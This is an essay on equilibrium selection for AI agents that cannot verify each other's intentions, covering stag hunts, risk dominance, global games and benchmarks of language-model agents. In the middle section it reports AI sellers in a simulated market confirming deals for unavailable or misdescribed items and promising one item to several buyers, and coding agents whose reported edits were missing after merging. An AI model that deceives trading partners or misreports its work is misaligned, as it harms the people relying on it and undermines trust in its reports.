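# Equilibrium selection among AI agents that cannot verify each other's intentions

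## Why do agents that want the same thing fail to coordinate?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. It models such a situation as a game with players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that rank results from one player's point of view, so an agent "wants" an outcome only in the sense that its payoff there is high. Many games have several equilibria, which are outcomes where no player would gain by changing only its own action. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the players reach. The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis worked on it in the 1960s with examples about people. It now also concerns AI agents, systems that run on large language models, choose actions and send messages for a person or a company.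 Two agents that serve different owners usually cannot check each other's intentions.

### A joint plan with two equilibria

Suppose agents A and B belong to different owners. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to join a shared plan or hold back. If both join, each earns 10. An agent that joins alone earns 0. If both hold back, each earns 6. In version 1 of the example, an agent that holds back while the other joins also earns 6, because its fallback does not depend on the partner. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

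| Version 1 | B joins | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| A holds back | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Checking the four cells finds two of them. When both agents join, either one that switched would drop from 10 to 6, so both stay. When A joins and B holds back, A has 0 and could have 6 by holding back too, so the cell is unstable, and the mirror-image cell is unstable for the same reason. When both hold back, an agent that switched to joining would fall from 6 to 0, so again both stay. (If the agents may randomise there is a third equilibrium, in which each joins with probability 0.6. It pays each of them only 6 on average, and a small shift in one agent's odds gives the other a reason to abandon it.)

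Both agents prefer the outcome where both join, but being rational does not guarantee that they will reach it. A rational agent picks the action that does best given what it expects of the other, which here means doing whatever it expects the other to do. Knowing that B is rational does not help A, since a rational B might join or hold back. Game theorists have proposed extra principles for selecting one outcome, such as risk dominance, which favours the action that is safer against an unpredictable partner, but these go beyond rationality.

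In experiments with simple two-player coordination games, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*) found that people who could not communicate converged on an equilibrium that was worse for both players than another available one. This matched the results of earlier studies.

### Four kinds of game

Some failures to work together have a different structure and need quite different remedies. The simplest case is pure matching, as when two agents must store data in the same format and neither cares which.

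| Pure matching | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Agents that want the same thing can fail to coordinate because the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one match to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells Schelling's case of a couple who lose each other in a department store. If the store has four floors, there are four equilibria, one for each floor where both might search. If each picked a floor at random, they would meet one time in four.

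In a stag hunt, one match is better for everyone but riskier to aim at. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Versions 1 and 2 are both stag hunts. In version 2, an agent that holds back while the other joins earns 8.

| Version 2 | B joins | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A holds back | 8, 0 | 6, 6 |

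Both joining is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner joins gets 10 by joining and 8 by holding back. Both holding back is also an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner holds back gets 6 by holding back and 0 by joining. Joining is the only action that can leave an agent with nothing, so an agent that doubts its partner enough will hold back, and two such agents get 6 each.

The battle of the sexes, named after a textbook story about a couple planning an evening out, is a matching game where the players prefer different matches. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) contains an example. Two AI assistants, each working for a different team lead, must agree on a slot for a one-hour meeting without seeing each other's calendars. In one of the 50 calendar pairs, one lead asks for 11:00 and the other for 13:00. The meeting goes ahead only if both assistants end up with the same slot.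 The version of the game below uses made-up payoffs and leaves out the other six slots.

| Battle of the sexes | B holds 11:00 | B holds 13:00 |
|---|---|---|
| A holds 11:00 | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| A holds 13:00 | 0, 0 | 6, 10 |

Either match beats none, but the two assistants can miss each other by both insisting, or by both giving way.

In version 3 of the running example, the payoff for holding back while the other agent joins rises to 14, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

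| Version 3 | B joins | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| A holds back | 14, 0 | 6, 6 |

Now an agent does better by holding back whether its partner joins (14 against 10) or not (6 against 0). The only equilibrium is for both to hold back and get 6 each, so there is no equilibrium selection problem. Hume described a similar problem in 1740, but with the moves in sequence. Two farmers each need the other's help to bring in a harvest, and their corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later reasons that her neighbour will have nothing to gain from helping her once his own crop is in, so she does not help him, and both lose part of their crop.

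In practice, a stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma in what an agent gains most from doing when it is certain that its partner will join. In versions 1 and 2 it does best by joining too, but in version 3 it can get 14 by not joining.

"Wanting the same thing" therefore has a strict sense, in which agents rank all outcomes the same way, as in pure matching, and a loose sense, in which they agree only on which outcome is best, as in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, A joining alone is the worst result for A but not for B. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" mainly for the strict sense in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how groups of AI agents can go wrong. They think such failures will tend to diminish as AI systems get better at communicating, because one agent can announce its choice and the others have no reason not to follow. This argument works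 well for pure matching but poorly for version 2, where an agent that plans to hold back still gains if its partner joins (8 instead of 6), and so has a motive to announce that it will join.

### What an agent may be unable to verify

A partner's "intentions" can mean at least three different things: what it is about to do, what it is trying to achieve, or what program or training produces its choices.

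B's planned action matters most directly, because if A could verify that B will join, A could join in version 1 and ignore everything else about B. Agents often cannot verify even the actions a partner reports having already taken. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of pairs of coding agents, documents cases where one agent reports an edit at particular line numbers, but the other cannot check it because it is working on a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code). The two branches can then merge without an error message even though the reported edit is missing.

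Goals are harder to verify. A may believe that it is playing version 1 when B's owner has given B the payoffs of version 3, in which case A joins and earns 0. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a partner can see of another agent's goals. The experiment simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents and copied it, changing only the instructions and underlying model of the same 20 agents and keeping their personas, inventories and trading histories. In some copies these agents had ordinary instructions, and in others they were told to exploit other traders. The study measured the share of these sellers' deals that were confirmed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that share was 33.4% under the exploitative instructions, but it was already 15.4% under the ordinary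 ones, which did not tell sellers to cheat. Buyers could see listings, messages and ratings, but not the sellers' instructions.

Agents that share a goal may still pursue it in ways their partners don't expect. In a small demonstration, Hammond and colleagues paired two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. One had learned to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling to the left, as in India. The base models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, so the result doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur, but it shows that two agents can share a goal completely and still fail to coordinate because of a difference in training that neither can see. Differences in competence can be just as hard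 to detect. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings in an office market, and in some runs the company secretly gave part of the staff a weaker model. Sellers with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 got an average of $24.18 from buyers with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with $18.63 from buyers who also had Opus. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically.

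Of the three, knowledge of a partner's goals looks the most reassuring, and in a stag hunt it is not enough.

### Doubting that one is trusted

Suppose A knows that B is sincere, meaning that B has the payoffs of version 1 and would join if it expected A to. But A thinks there is an even chance that B's doubts about A will keep B out. Joining then earns A an expected 5 (half of 10), while holding back earns a certain 6. A therefore holds back, even though it wants the plan to succeed and doesn't suspect B's motives. B may reason the same way about A and also hold back, which would confirm each agent's doubt that the other would join.

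Coordination can also fail because agents doubt each other's expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a couple trying to find each other in a store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he has a high enough expectation that Liz will go there. She will go only if she expects him to go, so he needs to expect that she expects this. She also needs to expect that he expects her to go, and so on. If an expectation is missing at any level, the ones that depend on it can fail too.

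A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which leaves no one uncertain about whether the others know. In the encyclopedia's example, each student in a class has privately heard that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

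Common knowledge that both agents will join would settle version 1, but a strong enough expectation would too, even if it falls short of knowledge. Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. He later called the term unfortunate, because he had analysed a kind of shared belief that might be false.

Agents that lack such expectations still face strategic uncertainty, meaning that they do not know what the others will do even when they know all the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes this uncertainty among soldiers before a battle, who realise that what makes sense for each of them depends on what the rest will do. This realisation, more than the danger itself, gives them a sound reason to run.

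### Shared code, markets and calendars

Agents with different owners typically have no common planner, which a single owner could put in charge of several agents. They receive their tasks separately, they may never have trained together, and each holds information its owner would prefer to keep private.

The clearest measurements come from software. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents separate requests that touched the same program. A single version of the code could always satisfy both requests. In "contradictory" pairs, the requests called for conflicting edits to the same passage, and in "complementary" pairs, the two changes had to share an interface. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded on 62% of the contradictory pairs and 86% of the complementary ones.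 Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, succeeded on 16% and 57%.

That drop alone is weak evidence about equilibrium selection, since an agent that doesn't know it has a partner isn't trying to coordinate with one. The runs in which each agent knew it had a peer are better evidence. Success in those runs was 26% and 60%, and neither gain was statistically significant. Giving the agents a message channel also closed little of the gap. Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished work helped far more, raising success to 54% and 77%, although only the rise on contradictory pairs was clearly more than chance.

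In markets, what agents cannot verify is usually whether others will keep their promises. Project Deal went smoothly. In the run that counted, agents for 69 Anthropic employees closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval of any of them. But the employees were colleagues who would meet in person to hand over the goods. The traders in BazaarBench were strangers who relied on ratings, and buyers could not inspect a shipped item before confirming the purchase. Under ordinary instructions, all five models that Wang and colleagues tested tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Some of this may be poor bookkeeping rather than deception, because the simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, but a buyer can lose the item either way. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) uses three financial games with many players,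 each with a coordinated outcome and a failure outcome, to study how individually capable agents can do harm through their interaction.

Scheduling comes closest to a textbook matching game. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five assistants private calendars and a series of meetings to place, each involving three of them. The assistants could exchange messages before each attendee independently wrote a slot into its own calendar. A meeting counted only if all three slots matched and earlier meetings stayed consistent. Every task had a solution. Across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the assistants placed between about 77% and 93% of their meetings. The models played in mixed groups, so each model's score partly reflects the performance of the others in its group.

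## Which equilibrium should an agent expect when it is unsure of its partner?

An agent that cannot check what its partner will do can still work out how confident it must be that its partner will join before it should join too. In version 1, let p be the probability that A assigns to B joining. If A joins, it earns 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of 10p. If A holds back, it earns 6 whatever B does. Joining is better when 10p is more than 6, so p must be above 0.6, which is A's threshold belief.

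In version 2, holding back pays 8 when B joins and 6 when B does not, an average of 8p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 2p. Joining pays an average of 10p, which is more than 6 + 2p only when p is above 0.75, a higher threshold than in version 1. The two equilibria still pay 10 and 6. A is more hesitant only because it now loses less by holding back when B joins.

The same calculation works for any symmetric game with two choices and these two equilibria. Let G be what an agent loses by holding back when its partner joins (4 in version 1, 2 in version 2), and let L be what it loses by joining when its partner holds back (6 in both). The threshold is L / (G + L). In version 3, the prisoner's dilemma, G is −4, so the formula gives a threshold of 3, which no probability can reach.

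### The better equilibrium and the safer one

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. In versions 1 and 2, this is the equilibrium where both agents join. In a symmetric two-choice game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action does best against a partner that is equally likely to choose either action. Joining would be risk-dominant if its threshold were below 0.5, but the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.75, so in each version the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where both agents hold back.

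When the two agents have different payoffs, Harsanyi and Selten's criterion takes what each agent would lose by leaving an equilibrium while the other stays, multiplies the two losses, and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. In version 1, the products are 4 × 4 = 16 for joining and 6 × 6 = 36 for holding back.

Harsanyi and Selten reached the criterion behind the symmetric test's even odds by imagining an outside observer who doesn't know how confident each agent is that its partner will join, and so treats every level of confidence from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In version 1 an agent joins only if its confidence is above 0.6, so the observer expects each agent to join with probability 0.4. Against such a partner, joining earns 4 on average and holding back earns 6. Both agents start from the observer's forecast, so both hold back. The procedure is definite, but it assumes a particular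 kind of ignorance instead of deriving it from what the agents know.

### Larger groups

Suppose a plan has the payoffs of version 1 but succeeds only if everyone in a group joins. An agent that joins earns 10 if all the others join and 0 otherwise. To join, it still needs the probability that all the others join to be above 0.6. If the others decide independently, each joining with probability q, then in a group of four the agent needs q³ to be above 0.6, which means q above about 0.84. In a group of ten, it needs q⁹ above 0.6, or q above about 0.94.

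| Group size | Others who must join | Probability of joining needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.94 |

The threshold depends heavily on whether the other nine agents choose independently. If they all follow the same rule, so that they either all join or all hold back, they act as a single partner and the threshold returns to 0.6. An agent can therefore be unsure how correlated the others' choices are, as well as how likely each of them is to join.

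### The case for expecting the better equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so their full theory selects joining in versions 1 and 2. The usual argument for this ranking, which goes back to Schelling, is that the two agents would quickly agree to join if they could talk. Each can work this out without talking and knows that the other can too, so the conversation seems unnecessary.

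Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, reply that this comes close to assuming that the agents reason as one. Each agent chooses alone, so the benefit to both of joining gives A a reason to join only if it makes B likely enough to join. In their example, you win $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but you would need to be at least 90% sure that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson think that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

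Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, accepts that the better equilibrium is plainly the "correct" one to aim at. But an agent should act on this principle only if it thinks the others find it clear enough to act on too. Harsanyi and Selten knew that their justification for ranking payoff dominance above risk dominance was weak, and Harsanyi dropped the ranking in a 1995 article that made risk dominance the criterion.

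I find the replies persuasive as far as they go, but they don't show that agents should expect the safer equilibrium.

They only remove one reason for expecting the better equilibrium. Arguing for the safer one requires explaining where the agents' doubts come from.

### How a small doubt about payoffs spreads

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) gives such an argument. In a global game, each agent observes the payoffs with its own small error, so the agents do not know exactly which game they are playing.

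The payoff of holding back is now an unknown s instead of 6, and the other payoffs are the same as in version 1. Before the game, s is equally likely to take any value in a range that extends below 0 and above 10. Each agent sees s plus a small error, which averages zero and is independent of the other agent's error.

An agent with a reading above 10 holds back regardless of what it expects its partner to do, because joining never yields more than 10. An agent whose reading is 10 or slightly below also holds back. Its partner's reading is as likely to be higher as lower, so there is a roughly even chance that the partner sees more than 10 and holds back. Joining therefore yields about 5 on average at best, while holding back yields about 10. This lowers the boundary above which agents hold back, and the same reasoning applies at the new boundary. The process continues as long as the boundary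 is above 5, because an agent there expects at most 5 from joining and more than 5 from holding back.

The elimination also works upwards from low readings. An agent with a reading below 0 joins whatever its partner does, because holding back would leave it worse off. At a reading of about 0, its partner is at least as likely to join as not, so joining earns the agent about 5 or more, while holding back earns nothing. Repeating this reasoning raises the boundary below which agents join until it also reaches 5. Agents therefore join when their reading is below 5 and hold back when it is above 5.

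At s = 6, the value in version 1, both agents hold back and get 6 each, even though both know s almost exactly and would prefer that both join.

The size of the errors changes the number of steps but not the end point. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the upper boundary falls from 10 to about 8.5, then to 7.5, 6.9, 6.4, 6.0 and 5.7, so six steps rule out joining for an agent with a reading of 6. Smaller errors make each step shorter, so more steps are needed. The chain continues because the agents never have common knowledge that s is below 10, however accurate their readings are.

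Few agents would reason through a chain like this, and Crawford doubts that people do in experiments or in ordinary life. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that in a large class of these games an agent can reach the same choice without that reasoning, by assuming that every possible share of the others joining is equally likely and picking the best action on that assumption. With one partner, this means assuming even odds that the partner joins, and the best action at those odds is the risk-dominant one.

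### When the result depends on the noise

For games with two agents and two choices, van Damme and Carlsson showed that the result holds for a wide range of error distributions and prior beliefs. The result requires that each action be the best choice at some possible values of s, whatever the partner does, even if those values are unlikely. The private errors must also be small compared with the agents' prior uncertainty about s.

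In the lecture notes *Global Games*, Yildiz works out what happens when that last condition fails. Suppose the agents share a prior estimate of s, for instance from a public forecast, and then each takes a private reading. If the shared estimate is precise enough compared with the readings, the cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, depending on where the estimate is centred. In one of Yildiz's cases, translated into the payoffs used here, a shared estimate centred near 3.5 raises the cut-off to 6. If the shared estimate is more precise still, the game can have several equilibria again. The global-game prediction therefore applies less to agents that rely on the same public data than to agents that rely mostly on their own measurements.

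Uncertainty selects an equilibrium only if it also concerns something the agents have in common. Van Damme and Carlsson consider a case in which each agent independently has a small chance e of getting an outside offer worth more than 10, and otherwise has a fallback of 6. An agent without an offer can still join if 10 × (1 − e) is at least 6, so joining remains an equilibrium for two agents as long as e is no higher than 0.4. If ten agents must all join, the limit is about 0.055. Holding back is also an equilibrium in this case, and the uncertainty does not select between the two.

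Theories that agree about pairs of agents disagree about larger groups. Van Damme and Carlsson compared their own global game with Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance and two rules from the economist Werner Güth. Under the first rule, which Güth developed with Bernd Kalkofen, each agent chooses what would be best if every other agent tossed a fair coin. The second takes the loss each agent would suffer by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, multiplies these losses together, and compares the products across equilibria. For a plan that pays 10 only if everyone joins, the table gives the value of s above which agents hold back under each theory.

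| Rule | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dominance (Harsanyi and Selten) | 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Global game | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Fair coins (Güth and Kalkofen) | 5 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Product of losses (Güth) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The global-game figure is 10 divided by the number of agents because, when an agent's reading of s is at the cut-off, all the others join only if that reading is the highest in the group. In a group of n agents, the chance of that is 1 in n. The rules differ because they are based on different assumptions about how strongly the other agents' choices are correlated. At s = 6, an agent should hold back under all four rules, for every group size in the table.

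*Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extended the theory to any number of agents and actions, for games in which a higher action by one agent makes higher actions more attractive to the others. A single outcome still remains as the errors shrink, but that outcome can depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which an agent is unlikely to know when dealing with strangers.

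### Rare mistakes over a long time

A separate argument for the safer equilibrium requires hardly any reasoning from the agents. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one version in 1993, and Peyton Young published another that year. Both versions model a population whose members meet repeatedly, usually switch to the action that does best against the population's current mix of actions, and occasionally make a mistake.

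Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs to play version 1, and all of them join. Joining stays the better choice until the share of joiners falls to 0.6, so it takes about 40 mistakes to tip the population towards holding back. If everyone starts by holding back, it takes about 60 mistakes to tip the population towards joining. When mistakes are rare, 60 at once are far less likely than 40. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the population therefore spends almost all of its time holding back. Game theorists call such a state stochastically stable. In version 2 the numbers are 25 and 75, so the safer equilibrium has an even larger advantage.

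The "almost all of its time" result may hold only over a very long period. If each agent errs with probability 0.01, a population of 100 has about a 1 in 10⁵² chance of making the 40 or more mistakes in one round that would bring joining to its tipping point. If it starts out joining, it will practically always continue. A group of five needs only two mistakes to reach the tipping point, which happens about once in a thousand rounds. The long-run argument is therefore much more informative about small groups than large ones, unless agents in a large population interact mainly with a few neighbours.

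The argument also assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every state. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that other assumptions about mistakes can make any stable outcome the long-run outcome. If agents err with probability 0.01 when everyone holds back but only 0.0001 when everyone joins, 40 mistakes away from joining are as unlikely as 80 away from holding back, and joining becomes the long-run outcome. Crawford's more basic objection is that people make fewer unpredictable choices as they learn what to expect from one another, so a population can settle on one equilibrium and stay there. Which equilibrium it settles on then depends more on its early history than on the number of mistakes needed to leave.

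The equilibrium also depends on how agents learn. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds that cultural learning leads to cooperation more often than learning in which individuals update their own beliefs.

### What changes if agents like risk

The calculations so far assume that agents care only about average payoffs. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) dropped that assumption and studied where a learning population ends up. Their agents value an uncertain payoff R at (1/β) × ln E[exp(βR)], where E stands for the average. A positive β gives good outcomes more weight and makes the agent risk-seeking, while a negative β gives bad outcomes more weight and makes it risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the average payoff.

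This changes the threshold belief because each payoff x in the earlier formula becomes exp(βx). In version 1, the threshold is now (exp(6β) − 1) / (exp(10β) − 1), which falls as β rises and drops below 0.5 at a β of about 0.08. An agent with that β is indifferent between a certain 6 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing. If mistakes are equally likely in every state and the population is large, agents more risk-seeking than this join in the long run, and the rest hold back. In version 2, the switch happens at a β of about 0.19, where an agent values the same coin toss at about 7.1, compared with the toss's average payoff of 5.

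Mohammadi and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the one with the best worst case. It also holds, with a different switching point, if agents make mistakes less often when the resulting loss is larger. Risk attitudes make no difference when one equilibrium is at least as good in both joint payoff and worst case, and strictly better in one of them. In their example, two agents earn 4 each if both join and 2 each if both hold back, while a lone joiner earns 1 and its partner earns 0. Joining has the higher joint payoff and the better worst case, so a large population selects it at any risk attitude β.

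In another simulation, two populations of 100 agents preferred different equilibria. When only the first population was made more risk-seeking, more runs ended at its preferred equilibrium, though the point at which this happened depended on the second population's attitude to risk. An owner who could set an agent's β might therefore change which outcome the whole system reaches. But one risk-seeking agent among cautious strangers joins more often than it should, and earns 0 when they hold back.

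### What people do

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known test with people. Groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each person earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. After each round they learned the group's lowest effort.

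Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned $0.10. Every outcome in which all choose the same level is an equilibrium, and higher levels are better for everyone. A person deciding only between 7 and 1 with a single partner earns more on average by choosing 7 if the partner will choose 7 with a probability above 0.5. In a group of 15 where the others decide independently, each of them would have to choose 7 with a probability above about 0.95.

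In the first round, 31% chose 7 and only 2% chose 1, according to Crawford's account. Payoff dominance, which selects 7, described these choices poorly, and risk dominance, which selects 1 in groups of this size, described them far worse. Over the following rounds, however, the groups drifted towards the lowest effort. People who had chosen more than the minimum usually moved only part of the way down towards it, but choices varied enough that someone went below the previous minimum in 9 of the 13 cases where it could still fall.

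The same people then played in pairs, with a new partner each round. In the first round 37% chose an effort of 7, and effort showed little or no trend. The comparison is not a clean test of group size, because the players had already seen coordination fail in the large group. But that experience would probably have lowered their efforts, so it is unlikely to explain why effort did not fall in pairs.

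In later experiments by the same researchers, pay depended on the median effort of nine people. One cautious person could no longer hold down everyone's pay, and groups stayed at whatever median they had started with. In one version of this game, all six groups settled on an inefficient equilibrium. The researchers then had 18 people bid for the nine places in each round, and all eight groups reached the efficient equilibrium within three to five rounds. Paying a high price made sense only for someone who expected high effort from the group, so everyone who paid it had some evidence that the others expected high effort too.

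Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested how the threshold belief relates to joining. They pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants, and ran a new one in which students played 16 stag hunts per round for 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. Participants joined more often when the threshold was lower. By the last round, 97% joined in the game with the lowest threshold (0.24) and 9% in the game with the highest (0.91). In a game with a threshold of 0.62, close to version 1, 20% joined.

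Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria predicted these choices reliably. In some sessions of the earlier experiments, everyone ended up joining even though holding back was risk-dominant. Ordinary differences in attitude to money risk do not seem to explain the results. Dal Bó and colleagues paid some participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, which gives even a cautious person a reason to maximise average points, and by the last round this made no significant difference in any of the 16 games. This is consistent with the theorem of Mohammadi and colleagues, which concerns long-run learning rather than play over 15 rounds.

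Context had a larger effect. When a different set of participants played only the game with the 0.62 threshold, instead of 16 games at once, joining rose to high levels as they gained experience. Even within the 16-game design, one game with a threshold of about 0.43 ended with more than 90% joining in one session and fewer than 20% in another. A newcomer who knew the payoffs but not which of those two groups it would meet could not have worked out whether to join.

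## What do AI agents choose when they cannot talk?

In version 1, an agent should in theory join if it thinks its partner is more than 60% likely to join. An agent built on a language model may instead recognise a stag hunt from its training data and give the textbook answer, or react to a word like "disaster" in the prompt. Experiments in which agents cannot exchange messages before choosing give some evidence about which of these happens, especially when researchers change only the payoffs or only the wording.

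### Stag hunts told as stories

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI, of which 317 are stag hunts. GPT-5.1 wrote and screened the scenarios, each of which describes a single decision from both parties' points of view. Each of the 15 models recommended an action to each party separately, and the researchers paired its two answers.

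The stories rank the outcomes but give no numbers, so the model cannot calculate a threshold belief. The payoffs behind the stories also don't all produce the same threshold. GPT-5.1's instructions for stag hunts put the payoff for holding back alone below the payoff when both hold back. In version 1, lowering the payoff for holding back alone from 6 to 5 would reduce the threshold from 0.6 to 0.55. Lowering it to 3 would reduce the threshold to 0.46 and make joining the risk-dominant choice. The better equilibrium can therefore also be the safer one, so a model that joins in these scenarios is not always choosing one over the other.

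Averaged over the models, both parties joined in 57% of the stag hunts and both held back in about 19%. In most of the remaining 24%, one joined and the other did not, even though the same model was advising both. Results varied widely between models, as the selection below shows. The last column comes from a second run, in which the models saw only a table of payoffs with the options labelled A and B.

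| Model | Both join (story) | Both hold back (story) | Both join (payoffs only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 2% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 19% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 37% |

Sampling noise does not explain these differences. When Cobben and colleagues repeated the story version five times on 50 of the stag hunts, a typical model's rate varied by only a few percentage points.

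Llama 3.3 70B went from mostly joining to mostly not joining, although the underlying payoffs were the same. Claude Opus 4.5 moved the other way. This is strong evidence that presentation matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the story, because the second run also included numbers that the first had left out. Numbers alone can have an effect, as in two other kinds of game in the benchmark, where adding the payoffs to the story lowered the share of best joint outcomes by an average of 10.6 points across 14 models.

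Recognising the game doesn't seem to determine what agents choose. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both named the type of game correctly about 96% of the time, yet both players joined in 31% of the stag hunts between GPT-5.2 agents and 85% of those between Gemini 3 Flash agents. This is consistent with textbook accounts of the stag hunt, which describe two equilibria and give reasons for each.

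### Matching on which equilibrium?

Measuring only whether agents match can hide this disagreement. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games over 51,906 trials. Cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but in the six coordination games every model matched its partner between 62% and 85% of the time.

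Two of those six games are stag hunts. In the first, agents earn 4 each if both join and 2 each if both hold back. If only one joins, it earns nothing and the other earns 3. The threshold is 2/3. In the second, the payoffs are 5, 3, 0 and 4 in the same order, and the threshold is 0.75, as in version 2.

The matching rate does not measure how the models responded to these thresholds, because a pair that always holds back scores as well as a pair that always joins. The rate also pools the stag hunts with four other games, including one in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. The agents played ten rounds and saw the full history. The nine most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only with scripted partners, once per pairing. An agent whose partner always picks the same option can match it from the second round on by copying it, without having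 to predict what a stranger will do.

Affonso controlled for wording better than most, by giving the options neutral letters and shuffling their order. The public dataset includes the choices from each round, so anyone could extract the models' first moves in the two stag hunts.

### Raising the price of joining

If a model calculates, its choices should change when the payoffs do. Malenfant tested this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (July 2026) with a game in which two agents each face a decision with one secretly unsafe option. Only the other agent can identify that option, by paying for a query, and it can then post a warning. An agent that does not query earns a reward for a small task instead. The agents cannot communicate until they have decided whether to query.

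At the standard query cost of 0.10, the payoffs are those below, provided that agents post and heed their warnings and that an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option. (It is the option that looks best, so this is likely.)

| Costly query | B queries | B does its own task |
|---|---|---|
| A queries | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| A does its own task | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt with little to gain from joining. If B queries, A gains 0.05 by querying too, but if B does not, A loses 0.45 by querying. An agent that counts only its own payoff therefore does better by querying only when the probability that B queries is above a threshold of 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9.

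The threshold rises with the cost of a query, from 0.7 when queries are free to 1 at a cost of 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.30 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 0.30 the agents are jointly better off if both stick to their own tasks.

Malenfant ran 45 episodes at each query cost for each of five commercial-scale models. GPT-5.6 Sol queried 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 always queried when it was free, but its rate fell to 45.6% at 0.30 and 13.3% at 0.40. Fable 5 queried much less often, 55.6% of the time when queries were free and only 5.6% at a cost of 0.15.

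All three models responded to cost, so they were not following a fixed habit. But Sol does not seem to apply the threshold, because it kept querying at costs where a self-interested agent would have stopped whatever it believed about its partner. It stopped only around the point where querying no longer benefited the pair. Sol behaved as if it were choosing for both agents, which worked when its partner was another copy of Sol, although van Damme and Carlsson thought a lone agent was not entitled to reason this way.

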